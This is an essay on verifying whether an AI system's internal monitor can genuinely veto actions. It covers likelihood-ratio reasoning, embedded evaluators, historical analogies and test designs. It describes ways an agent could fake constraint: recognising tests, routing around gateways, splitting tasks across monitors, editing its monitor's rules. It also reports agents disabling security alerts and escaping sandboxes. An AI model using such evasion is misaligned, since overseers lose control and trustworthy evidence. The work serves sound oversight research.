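# Verifying whether an AI's internal divisions are genuine or staged

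## What a genuine division inside an AI would be

In an AI system with an internal division, one part checks or limits another. The checking part is usually a monitor, which examines the plans or actions of the rest of the system and objects to some of them. An objection that blocks an action is a veto. These checks have become more important as AI systems have moved from answering questions to working as agents, programs that run commands, send messages and change files with little supervision. An agent can do harm before anyone reviews its actions, and a developer who can show that the system contains a working check has an argument for letting it run.

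Suppose a company says of its AI system that "a separate monitor inside this system can veto any action". The party that makes such a claim is the prover, usually the company but sometimes the AI itself when someone asks it. The outside party that checks the claim is the verifier. The division is genuine if the monitor's objection would stop an action that the rest of the system would otherwise take. The division is staged if the system produces signs of constraint, such as objections, blocked actions and log entries, while a single process decides the outcome.

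A genuine division and a staged one look alike most of the time. A planner and its monitor agree about nearly everything the system does, and when they agree, an observer can't tell which of them determined the outcome. Even a long record of vetoes is weaker evidence than it seems, because a staged system can block only the actions that don't affect its goals. Only conflicts over something that matters can distinguish a genuine division from a staged one, and such conflicts are rare.

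Some divisions are neither genuine nor staged, because a company may build its monitor in good faith but make a mistake. A verifier should care about the difference, even if anyone harmed hardly would, because a staged division, unlike an ordinary bug, might adapt to an inspection.

The way to start is to take the company's sentence apart and ask what would make each piece of it true. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends much the same procedure to outside evaluators: take a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. (Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, the covert subversion of their developers in pursuit of unintended goals.)

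### "Inside this system"

These words could describe four quite different pieces of machinery.

In the simplest genuine division, the agent and the monitor are separate programs on separate servers, and the monitor's server holds the passwords needed for anything to reach the outside world. An engineer can draw the boundary between them on a network diagram.

A developer may instead join separately trained networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are numbers fixed by training. To turn an input into an output, it computes other numbers, called activations, layer by layer. A developer can train a small network to recognise dangerous requests and place it in front of a large one, in the same program on the same machine. Each has its own weights, and an engineer can delete either and still run the other. Networks joined this way may still share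 training data and the people who chose it. Sometimes they also start from the same weights, because the developer made the monitoring network by further training a copy of the model it monitors.

Another possible division is between modules within one network. A single training run produced all the weights, and the claim is that some of them do the checking. Nobody set the boundary in advance, so researchers have to find it by measurement, and they may find that the same activations are used for both planning and checking.

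Finally, a single model can write in several voices. It can write a proposal under the name "Planner", an objection under the name "Critic", and then a ruling. The same weights produce every line, so the Critic is part of the system in roughly the way a character is part of a novelist.

Real products mix these arrangements, and the word "monitor" fits all of them, so a prover can easily make a claim about one that the public takes as a claim about another. A verifier should first ask the prover which arrangement it means.

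### Five properties

The rest of the company's sentence yields four properties that a genuine division needs, and a fifth that the sentence leaves out.

Calling the checking part "separate" implies that someone could switch off or alter it and leave the rest able to work, and the reverse. If the company runs two copies of one model on two machines, one to act and one to review, the hardware is completely separate, but the copies have identical weights. An argument that misleads one will probably mislead the other, and if training gave the acting copy a hidden goal, it gave the reviewing copy the same goal.

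That pair lacks the independent judgement that the word "monitor" implies. The verdict should depend on the action under review, not on what the acting part would gain from approval. An experiment can test this by holding the action fixed, varying what the acting part stands to gain, and seeing whether the verdict changes with it. A verdict decided by coin toss would pass, so the experiment must also make the action more dangerous and check that the verdict responds.

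Saying that a monitor "can veto" an action means that it has the power to stop it. A monitor trained by a different team on different data might judge independently and catch many bad actions, yet stop none of them because its objections only go to a log that someone reads later. The opposite failure is just as easy to build. A gateway may refuse to release any action without the monitor's approval, while the monitor reads only a summary that the agent wrote. That monitor can stop any action, but its judgement isn't independent because the agent controls what it sees.

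If a monitor can block "any action", the agent must have no way around it. A gateway may block every payment the monitor objects to, yet still let the agent leave a script where another program will run it overnight. Monitors already in use do miss some actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, found an exploit that agents at OpenAI could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring.

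The sentence leaves out persistence, the property that the constrained part cannot remove the check. A system might have every property listed so far on the day of the inspection and still lose the check later. If the agent's duties include maintaining the company's code, and that code contains the monitor's rules, the check lasts only as long as the agent leaves it alone. Legal limits on a ruler who can repeal them have the same weakness. The agent can also change the monitor gradually if a developer retrains it each month on examples that the agent labelled. Persistence is worth little alone, because a chip that nobody can reprogram constrains nothing if it approves every request.

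Even if an agent cannot disable its monitor, the developer can still turn it off when it slows the product down. If the developer is the prover, a verifier needs to know who besides the agent could remove the monitor, and whether anyone outside the company would notice.

An action gets through if any one of the five properties fails, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. If a verifier is 90% confident of each property, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

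The four arrangements differ in which properties they have from the start. Parts on separate machines are separate by construction, and an engineer can test whether one can stop another, but whether they judge independently remains open, as the example of the two copies shows. Separately trained networks have a stronger case for independence if their training really differed. Every property of a module inside one network has to be shown by measurement. Voices in one model's text have no separateness to begin with, and their power to stop anything is in doubt until someone shows that the written ruling controls what the system then does.

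### Who is looking, and at what

The prover's choice of what to reveal determines how many of these properties a verifier can examine. With black-box access, the verifier can only send requests and read the outputs. With white-box access, it can also see the weights and internal activity. Intermediate levels of access are useful too, such as permission to read a model's raw chain of thought, the working text it writes before its answer. Some of the relevant evidence is outside the model. For a monitor on its own server, the source code, the list of who holds which password, and an interview with the engineer who set it up may matter more than any weights.

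A black-box test can catch a veto failing, but ruling out routes around it requires inspecting the code and infrastructure. Such a test also provides little evidence about whether two functions inside one network are separate.

The verifier could be a regulator, a customer or a foreign government. In late 2026 evaluators come mostly from a handful of nonprofits and firms, and they work by invitation. According to WAMC's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), no law requires outside evaluation or sets its extent, though the European Union's AI Act recommends it to large developers. Evaluators have often had little time with a model. WAMC reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its release and got four. A voluntary standard among evaluators says that at least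 20 are often necessary.

In September 2026, after agents at OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to have embedded evaluators. These are outside staff who work within the company with access like an employee's. The two companies have since carried this out quite differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public. SecureBio has a lower tier of access and needs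 approval to publish. Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Because a network's architecture is the plan of how its components connect, a verifier who is not allowed to see it would struggle to confirm that one component limits another.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies model internals. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs.

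The specific terms are more restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from them for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff they may speak with. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit with access to raw chains of thought and at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use. Transluce may not publish results about such internal models, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

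Two of OpenAI's arrangements come closest to internal checks. Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. METR has a preliminary agreement to assess the company's monitors again, following an earlier stress test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and the work, but concluded that the terms fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

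Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By early December, Apollo, one of the assessors, was also in dispute with OpenAI. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had reduced the scope of the evaluation to one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders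 cannot yet tell how narrow the access is.

### The check and its surroundings

Even a verifier with complete access must still decide what the findings mean. On a railway, an interlocking prevents a signaller from clearing a signal while the points ahead are set the wrong way. An inspector can take it apart, try every combination of levers and become very sure that it works. But passengers' safety also depends on the track matching the diagram, drivers stopping at red signals, and no train entering by a line the interlocking doesn't cover. Confidence that the interlocking works is trust in the kernel, and confidence in everything else needed for it to keep passengers safe is trust in the context.

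In the company's system, the kernel is the gateway that refuses any action the monitor has not approved. Engineers can test it, read its code and perhaps prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. The context includes the assumptions that the code they read is the code now running and that everything the agent does passes through the gateway. Attestation, a statement signed by hardware, can support the first assumption. The context also includes the choice of what counts as an action in the specification. If leaving a file on a shared disk does not count, even a flawless proof about the gateway will not cover it.

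Power to stop depends largely on the kernel, a bounded mechanism that one can test almost exhaustively. The absence of other routes is much harder to establish because it depends largely on the kernel's context, which one cannot test as thoroughly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) applies similar reasoning to whole companies. It argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, and one of its examples is whether a company's monitors cover everywhere the model runs.

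For outside readers, the evaluators are also part of the context. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo may publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Readers of the eventual report will have to take some of it on trust, but they will at least know which parts.

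The timing of a check also matters. The interlocking works before an accident, while a recorder in the driver's cab shows afterwards that a train passed a red signal. Similarly, a verifier of the AI system can establish in advance that the gateway cannot release an unapproved action, or read the logs later to see whether one got out. How much a check helps after a breach depends on what somebody can still do about it. A bank may be able to recall a payment, but nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. A clean log may also mean only that no serious conflict has arisen yet. Later checks are still useful alongside earlier ones, because an odd entry in a log can expose a route that no inspector had thought to look for.

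### Weighing the evidence

All the evidence in the following sections, from staged emergencies to measurements inside a network, needs a common yardstick. The likelihood ratio supplies one. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if the division is genuine, divided by its probability if the division is staged. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, then gives:

odds after = odds before × (probability if genuine ÷ probability if staged)

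Suppose a verifier starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that a division is genuine rather than staged, with honest failures left aside for simplicity. The prover shows a log full of sensible objections. A genuine division would produce such a log with probability 0.98, and a staged one with probability 0.90. (These figures, like the ones below, are only illustrations.) The ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09, so the odds that the division is genuine rise to 1.09 to 1. That is a probability of about 52%, up from 50%, so the verifier has learned almost nothing.

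Now suppose the verifier arranges a conflict without warning. It sets up an action that the system would otherwise carry out and that the monitor ought to block, and watches the outside channel through which the action would take effect. A genuine division would pass with probability 0.90, since even good monitors miss things, and a staged one with probability 0.05. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises belief that the division is genuine from 50% to about 95%. A failure has a ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.95 and lowers that belief to about 10%.

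The two ratios differ almost entirely because staged divisions produce the log at a rate of 0.90 but pass the test at a rate of only 0.05. Genuine divisions do both at nearly the same rate, 0.98 for the log and 0.90 for the test. Collecting weak signs is therefore a poor substitute for such a test. It would take 34 signs like the log to match one test, and only if each sign were independent of the others, which they would not be if a single process wrote them all.

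The starting point counts as well. A verifier who began with 10% confidence in the company would reach 67% after the same successful test.

A verifier should worry more about the 0.05 than the 0.90. The prover can help establish the 0.90 by letting outsiders watch a working monitor many times. Justifying the 0.05 requires knowing how well a staged division could perform when it matters, which depends on whether the system can recognise the test. If it can do so often enough to pass with probability 0.45, the ratio drops from 18 to 2, and a pass raises a verifier's confidence that the division is genuine from 50% to only 67%. When the system is more capable than its examiners, they may have no good way to tell whether 0.05 or 0.45 is the right figure.

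## How outsiders have judged whether limits on rulers were real

For centuries, people outside governments have had to judge whether limits on rulers were real. When a king promised to obey his judges, or to raise no tax without Parliament's consent, his subjects had to decide whether to believe him. Historians know whether many of these promises were kept, so they can compare the signs people saw at the time with how well the limits later held. There are very few AI cases so far that allow this comparison.

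A ruler strong enough to grant a limit on his own power may also be strong enough to ignore it. Economists call this a problem of credible commitment. It harms rulers too, because a king will struggle to borrow money if nobody can make him keep his promises.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, ask why a king would repay a loan. One reason is that he may want another later. But a king who is losing a war cares little about loans he might need in ten years, and war drove many kings to borrow. Prompt repayment in peacetime is therefore poor evidence of what he will do when his throne is at risk.

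### England's kings and their creditors

The Stuart kings, who came to the English throne in 1603, faced many limits on paper. The common-law courts had declared royal grants of monopoly illegal in 1601, and Parliament passed a statute against them in 1624. The Crown evaded both. When a case went against the king, he could move it by proclamation to the Star Chamber, a court that served his interests, and win there. He also paid the judges and could dismiss them, as he did with two chief justices, Coke and Crew, after they ruled against the Crown. In the 1680s the kings turned to Parliament, issuing new charters to towns that elected its members. In the middle of the decade those towns returned 104 members, only one of whom belonged to the Whigs, the party that opposed the king.

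In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest, largely by compulsion. At the end of the year he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders agreed under pressure to another renewal each year, received no interest for several years, and were not repaid until 1628.

The Glorious Revolution of 1688 removed James II, and Parliament gave the crown to William III and Mary on new terms. North and Weingast argue that the terms worked because the king now needed other people's agreement to break a promise. He could not change the terms of a loan or raise a tax without Parliament, which represented people with wealth to lose, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. The Crown's opponents had dethroned two kings in forty years, so he had reason to take the threat of removal seriously. In return, Parliament voted enough tax to remove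 much of his motive for cheating.

Parliament's motives were no better than the king's, but North and Weingast argue that no single body could now confiscate property alone. Only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could authorise it, and independent courts could obstruct either. The Bank of England, which the government's creditors formed in 1694, added a private constraint. The Crown borrowed through the Bank, and if the Crown had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop payments, cutting off money the Crown was still drawing.

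North and Weingast use lenders' behavior as evidence. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and to £54 million by 1720, roughly a year's output of the whole economy. Meanwhile, the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 6–8% at the end of the decade and 3% in the 1730s. When a government borrows far more and pays a lower rate, lenders probably see less risk in lending to it than before.

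Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, dispute that reading. They found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. The rates moved with Dutch rates, which a change in England's constitution would not explain. Britain also borrowed at rates no lower than those of European countries that protected property less well. They conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

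Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that the size and length of loans are a better first test of lenders' trust than the interest rate. A higher rate increases what a king gains by defaulting, so a lender who distrusts him is safer lending less, and for a shorter time. On this view, distrust shows up mainly in loans that nobody made, which have no interest rate to record. England had no long-term funded debt from 1600 to 1693, but had £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715. Cox also separates long loans from short ones and finds that, by Sussman and Yafeh's own figures, the cost of long-term debt fell from about 13.5% in 1694 to 8.5% in 1699.

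The jump from no long-term lending to a great deal is hard to explain unless lenders had changed their minds about something. But the amounts lent don't show which part of the new constitution persuaded them, or how much their decision depended on William's chances in the war.

Cox also has a different account of what held the king. Dethronement was too dangerous and clumsy a punishment to use often, so Parliament relied on time limits. It had granted James II most of his revenue for life. It granted William the customs duties for six months, then for another six, then for a year. To measure the change, Cox took the income that Parliament could allow to lapse, discounted it for the wait, and divided by the king's total income:

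share at risk = T ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ ÷ (P + T)

Here T is the income that would lapse in n years, P is the permanent income and r is the discount rate. Under William and Mary, about £2.2 million of a yearly £2.9 million could lapse within a year. By this measure, at a discount rate of 10%, 69% of their income was at risk, compared with 7% for James II. Like the statute against monopolies, the grants were only written law, but the money would stop if Parliament did nothing.

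### Why a ruler would want a court that can depose him

Lenders and subjects have obvious reasons to want a king's power limited. Myerson (2008) argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that a king also has reason to accept limits before anyone forces him to, because without them he could not recruit the people he needs to win power. He uses a model from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do.

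An island yields its ruler a revenue of R a year. Challengers arrive at random, λ of them a year on average, and each time the ruler must win a battle to stay in power. If he has n captains and his rival has m, he wins with probability

p = nˢ ÷ (nˢ + mˢ)

where s sets how much numbers matter. Each battle costs a captain c, and everyone discounts future income at a rate δ. In Myerson's worked example, R is 90, λ is 0.2, c is 5, δ is 0.05 and s is 1.5.

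Captains fight first and collect their pay afterwards, for as long as their leader holds power. A captain will accept no less than c(δ + λ) ÷ p a year, where p is the chance of winning. Against an equal rival, p is 0.5, so the minimum is 5 × 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 2.5. Competition leads each leader to take on 30 captains, which costs the winner 75 of his yearly income of 90.

Once the leader has won and no challenger is in sight, he could stop paying his captains. If he keeps his promises, he has 15 a year left, and his prospects are worth 15 ÷ (0.25 − 0.2 × 0.5), or 100, allowing for the chance of losing each future battle. If he keeps all the revenue until the next challenger defeats him, they are worth 90 ÷ 0.25, or 360, so he will cheat. The captains can work this out too, so nobody will fight for him.

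The leader can try to solve this by giving the captains a court, where they can meet and turn on him together. In what Myerson calls a weak court, the captains hear about any cheating and all desert the leader at the next battle. That doesn't deter him, because he still enjoys the revenue until then, and the 360 he gets from cheating already assumes that he will lose the battle. In a strong court, the captains' loss of confidence immediately leads to a challenge, and he falls. Cheating is then worth nothing to him and honesty is worth 100, so the captains can believe his promises.

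The court works only if the captains learn of each other's grievances. An absolute ruler, in Myerson's sense, deals with each captain separately. If he cheats one, he loses only that captain, and the others keep fighting for the old pay, unaware that their odds have worsened. In the example, he would like to cut his 30 captains to about 21, and because they can foresee this, none will join him. When captains meet regularly, even an unexpected absence can warn the rest. They also have reason not to complain falsely, because by Myerson's formula a captain's place is worth 10 with a trusted leader and nothing once trust breaks down.

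A court's power depends on what its members expect of one another. The same people, under the same rules, might depose a leader for cheating one of them or might let it pass, and an outsider who knew only the rules and the number of seats couldn't tell which they would do. The court also protects its own members first, so a ruler can cheat people his courtiers don't regard as their own without losing standing at court.

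Myerson acknowledges that Stalin and Ivan the Terrible abused their own courtiers, and that such tyrants survive by spreading so much suspicion that nobody dares to organise against them. He treats them as exceptions, rulers whose early supporters misjudged them. Outsiders have to allow for this large exception. The model gives good reason to think sensible supporters would demand a strong court, but a ruler already in power may have had supporters who were not sensible.

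In *Accessing the State*, Meng proposes a more visible sign of real limits, namely that other elites have access to the state. She argues that institutions constrain a dictator only when they provide this access, because it strengthens his potential challengers and reduces his discretion over power and resources. A legislature that met often would still fail her test if its leading members controlled nothing.

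### Promises, rulings and obedience

In *The Credible Executive*, Posner and Vermeule (2007) argue that an honest leader has no simple way to show that he is well motivated, because a badly motivated one can make the same statements and give equally plausible reasons for his policies. Voters may therefore refuse the honest leader powers that they would like him to have. An AI company with a sound monitor has the same problem if it can only describe the monitor.

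*Sham Constitutions* (Law and Versteeg, 2013) compares the rights that constitutions promise with the rights that governments observe in practice. This identifies broken promises rather than harshness. Jailing critics breaks a promise if the constitution guarantees free speech, but the critics are no better off under a government that never promised it. The comparison depends on good evidence about the government's conduct, which has to come from a source other than the government.

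Court rulings against a government can mislead outsiders about whether its power is limited, though they seem to be better evidence than a text. Helmke (2002) found that Argentine judges ruled against governments chiefly when those governments were losing power. Judges who fear for their posts have good reason to distance themselves from such a government and please its successor. A run of rulings against the government may therefore come from judges with very little independence. Such rulings are stronger evidence of independence when the government is secure.

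To show that a limit is real, a ruling against the king also has to be obeyed. The Stuarts lost cases about monopolies and went on selling them, and they obtained their creditors' consent each year to a loan they were not repaying. A king who didn't intend to accept limits could easily produce defeats and ceremonies like these, so they are about equally likely whether or not the limits were real. He would find it much harder to fake obedience to a ruling that took away something he badly wanted, because he would have to give it up.

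Voluntary lending is good evidence that limits on a king are real, because creditors who misjudge him lose their own money and so have cause to look closely. The lending must be voluntary, since the Stuarts also raised large sums from people who had little choice. Even willing creditors can be wrong. The amount they risk measures their belief, mostly about whether the king will repay, which is only part of whether anyone can stop him.

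### How far the comparison with an AI holds

Political factions consist of separate people with interests of their own. Myerson's captains complain because the ruler cheated them, and England's Parliament guarded the property of people like its own members. A monitor inside an AI has no pay or property to lose. It objects because its training disposes it to, and if that training went wrong, it has no grievance that would lead it to object anyway. It also loses nothing by raising a false alarm, whereas a captain would. When one copy of a model reviews another, the reviewer is not a separate party in the way a courtier is separate from the king.

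People are also hard to alter. Charles I could dismiss Chief Justice Crew, but he could not change Crew's views and send him back to the bench. A developer can do that to a monitor, and so might an agent that gained access to the monitor's weights. The kings' tampering was also slow and public. Their new town charters alarmed landowners in both parties, and by 1688 James II had turned even his own supporters against him. Nobody would notice a change to a monitor's weights unless someone compared the file with the original.

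Copying does help in one way, since a verifier with a saved copy of an AI system can run the same conflict twice, with the monitor on and then off, and see whether the outcome changes. Nobody can rerun the 1690s with a weaker Parliament, which is partly why scholars still disagree about the interest rates.

The comparison is weakest where the AI is more capable than its examiners. London's merchants understood money about as well as the king's advisers did, and they could easily tell whether he had repaid them. They also knew roughly what £100,000 was worth to him. Verifiers may have no idea what a blocked action was worth to an AI, in which case they can't judge how much its obedience shows. An AI that understood its examiners well could also arrange to lose the conflicts that would impress them most.

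Lenders also had decades to learn, while an AI company may replace a model within months. Unlike most outside evaluators, lenders had their own money at risk. An insurer that had to pay for any damage would be closer to a lender, but only for losses it could survive.

The lessons that apply best to AI are those that don't require anyone to judge motives. Law and Versteeg's comparison needs little change. An evaluator can list what the company claims its monitor blocks, then use a source the company doesn't control to find out what gets through. Helmke's finding is a reason to discount vetoes of actions that the agent could no longer have completed.

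By analogy with Cox's measure, a verifier can ask what an agent would lose by defying its monitor, and how soon. If the agent's passwords expire every hour unless the monitor renews them, the agent is in William's position, and a verifier can confirm this by watching what happens when the monitor doesn't renew them. If the agent holds the passwords permanently and the monitor has to ask someone to revoke them, its position is closer to James II's. Even the stronger arrangement has a gap that Cox noticed in Parliament's powers. Parliament could refuse new debt, but when the taxes set aside for an old loan fell short, its veto could not produce the money to repay it. Likewise, a monitor can veto an agent's payment but cannot use that veto to make the agent raise an alarm.

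A developer could accidentally build in two faults from Myerson's model. The first is that if several monitors each see only a slice of an agent's work, they are like an absolute ruler's captains, and the agent can divide a harmful task so that none of them sees enough to object. Sharing information would help, although the monitors could then also mislead one another. The second is delay. The monitors may all flag an agent as having become untrustworthy but still leave it running until the next scheduled review, which makes them a weak court. In Myerson's example, cheating until the next battle was worth more than three times as much to the ruler as keeping his word.

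## What can be learned by watching and testing the system

A verifier can wait for a conflict within an AI system and watch which part wins, as the subjects of the Stuart kings had to do with their rulers' conflicts, but can also arrange conflicts. Another test is to tell different parts of the system different things and check whether the information spreads. Neither watching nor testing requires access to the system's weights.

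### Watching vetoes in ordinary use

The easiest approach is to let the system do its normal work, record the monitor's objections, and check what happened after each one. The evidence of what happened must come from a source the system cannot write to. For example, if an agent makes payments, the verifier can compare the monitor's log with the bank's statements. If a payment the monitor refused appears on a statement, either the veto had no power or the agent had another way to pay.

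Watching can also provide evidence about persistence, because it can go on for months and pick up changes that no examiner would have thought to test for. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an incident inside OpenAI that few examiners would have planned. A user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and switched off security alerts.

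A long record without failures is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that a veto fails with probability p each time it matters, and that the occasions are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time, and it is close to

p = 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred conflicts without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, and a thousand with a rate of up to 0.3%.

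It is easy to miscount n. A company might report a million actions without a breach, but if the agent and the monitor disagreed about only 40 of them, n is 40 and the bound is about 7.5%. If all 40 disagreements were trivial, the bound doesn't apply to serious ones. Forty attempts at the same payment, all stopped by the same rule, are closer to one trial than to 40.

### Planting violations

A verifier can create a serious conflict instead of waiting for one. It might give the agent a task that is easiest to finish by copying customer records to an outside server, which the verifier controls so that nothing leaks if the monitor misses the attempt. The test works only if the agent is willing to copy the records, just as a king's obedience to a ruling shows little about the court's power unless he wanted to do otherwise. If the company allows it, the verifier can confirm the agent's willingness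 by running the task with the monitor switched off. It should also mix in harmless tasks that look similar, because otherwise a monitor that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

Planting violations to see whether the monitor blocks them gives the most direct evidence of whether it can stop the agent. These tests are weaker evidence that the agent can't bypass the monitor, since they cover only the routes the verifier thought of. By varying what the agent gains from the violation, the verifier can also learn whether the monitor judges independently. By leaving the monitor's rules where the agent could change them, the verifier can learn something about whether the division persists.

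The 3/n bound assumes that the system treats a test like any other work. Suppose instead that a staged system recognises a share a of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves with probability v in each of the others. One test catches it with probability (1 − a)v, so the chance that n independent tests catch it at least once is

1 − (1 − (1 − a)v)ⁿ

If v is 0.05, recognition changes the result as follows.

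| Share of tests recognised (a) | Chance that 100 tests catch it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 59 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 119 |
| 0.9 | 39% | 598 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 5,990 |

If the system recognises every test, no number of tests is enough. The upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour also rises, from 3/n to 3/((1 − a)n), where a is the share of tests the system recognises. If a is 0.9, a hundred tests without misbehaviour show only that the system misbehaves in fewer than about 30% of the situations it does not recognise as tests.

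Suppose for simplicity that a genuine division always passes. A clean run of 100 tests then has a likelihood ratio of about 169 in favour of a genuine division if a staged system would recognise none of the tests, and about 1.65 if it would recognise nine in ten. In the second case, a verifier's confidence that the division is genuine would rise from 50% to only 62%.

Even the 39% in the table is too high if the verifier wrote all its tests from one template, because the system would recognise either all of them or none. If there is a 90% chance that it recognises the template, the chance of catching it is about 10%, however many tests the verifier writes. Ten tests that ten people wrote independently may be more likely to catch it than a thousand from one template.

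### Giving the parts different secrets

The third design tests whether the agent and the monitor share information that should be kept separate. The verifier gives each a different fact, questions them separately, and checks whether either knows something it could only have learned from the other. The facts must be random and new, because otherwise shared training could explain a correct answer.

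Suppose the verifier picks one of ten code names at random, tells only the agent, and asks the monitor to guess it. Over 20 rounds, with a new random pick each time, a monitor with no information about the name would average two correct guesses and would get six or more by luck about 1% of the time. Too few correct guesses are also suspicious, because a monitor that knows the name and avoids it will do worse than chance. A monitor guessing at random would have a 0.2% chance of getting all 60 rounds wrong in a 60-round test.

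Guessing games are easy to recognise as tests, so a better version gives the monitor a decision that the secret might influence. For example, the verifier could tell only the agent that a certain transaction is part of an audit. If the monitor then examines that transaction with unusual care, information has passed from the agent to the monitor.

This design mainly tests separateness. It also tests one condition of independent judgement, since a monitor that secretly receives the agent's preferences can follow them. It does not test whether the monitor can stop anything. Knowledge that has crossed from one part to another is strong evidence of a covert channel, a path for exchanging information that the system is not supposed to have. Finding no such knowledge is weaker evidence that there is no channel, because the parts may not have had a use for one during the test.

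Two copies of one model on separate machines would pass the test easily, even though they share weaknesses. The test cannot be applied to voices in a single model's text, because the model computes the Critic's lines from all the preceding text, including whatever the verifier told the Planner. Putting the voices in separate conversations would turn them into two copies of the model.

### How often models recognise tests

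The value of planted violations depends heavily on *a*, the share of tests that the system recognises. Published measurements cover safety tests in general rather than tests of internal monitors, but they give some idea of how large this share is.

AI models were already recognizing tests more often in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reviews that work. In Apollo Research's scheming tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. Anthropic found that a later model, Sonnet 4.5, mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end.

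Li and colleagues gave 12 models the records of 746 conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five closed questions about every record, such as whether it came from an evaluation, and chose the questions that worked best for that model. They calculated how often each model would score a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the ability to recognise tests in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

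These scores are not values of a, because a model may do better when Li and colleagues ask it directly than when nobody prompts it, and it may recognise a test without acting on it. The scores are also reliable only if models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. A model that hid its ability would score too low.

Anthropic has since looked in its models' internal activity for signs that they recognise a test. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each record from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reached that score in 43% of records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This measure comes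 closer to what a verifier needs because it concerns recognition that influences a decision. But cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour.

Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a program, which the company had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Better training and better recognition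 of tests could each produce such a drop, and the percentages are not enough to separate the two effects.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

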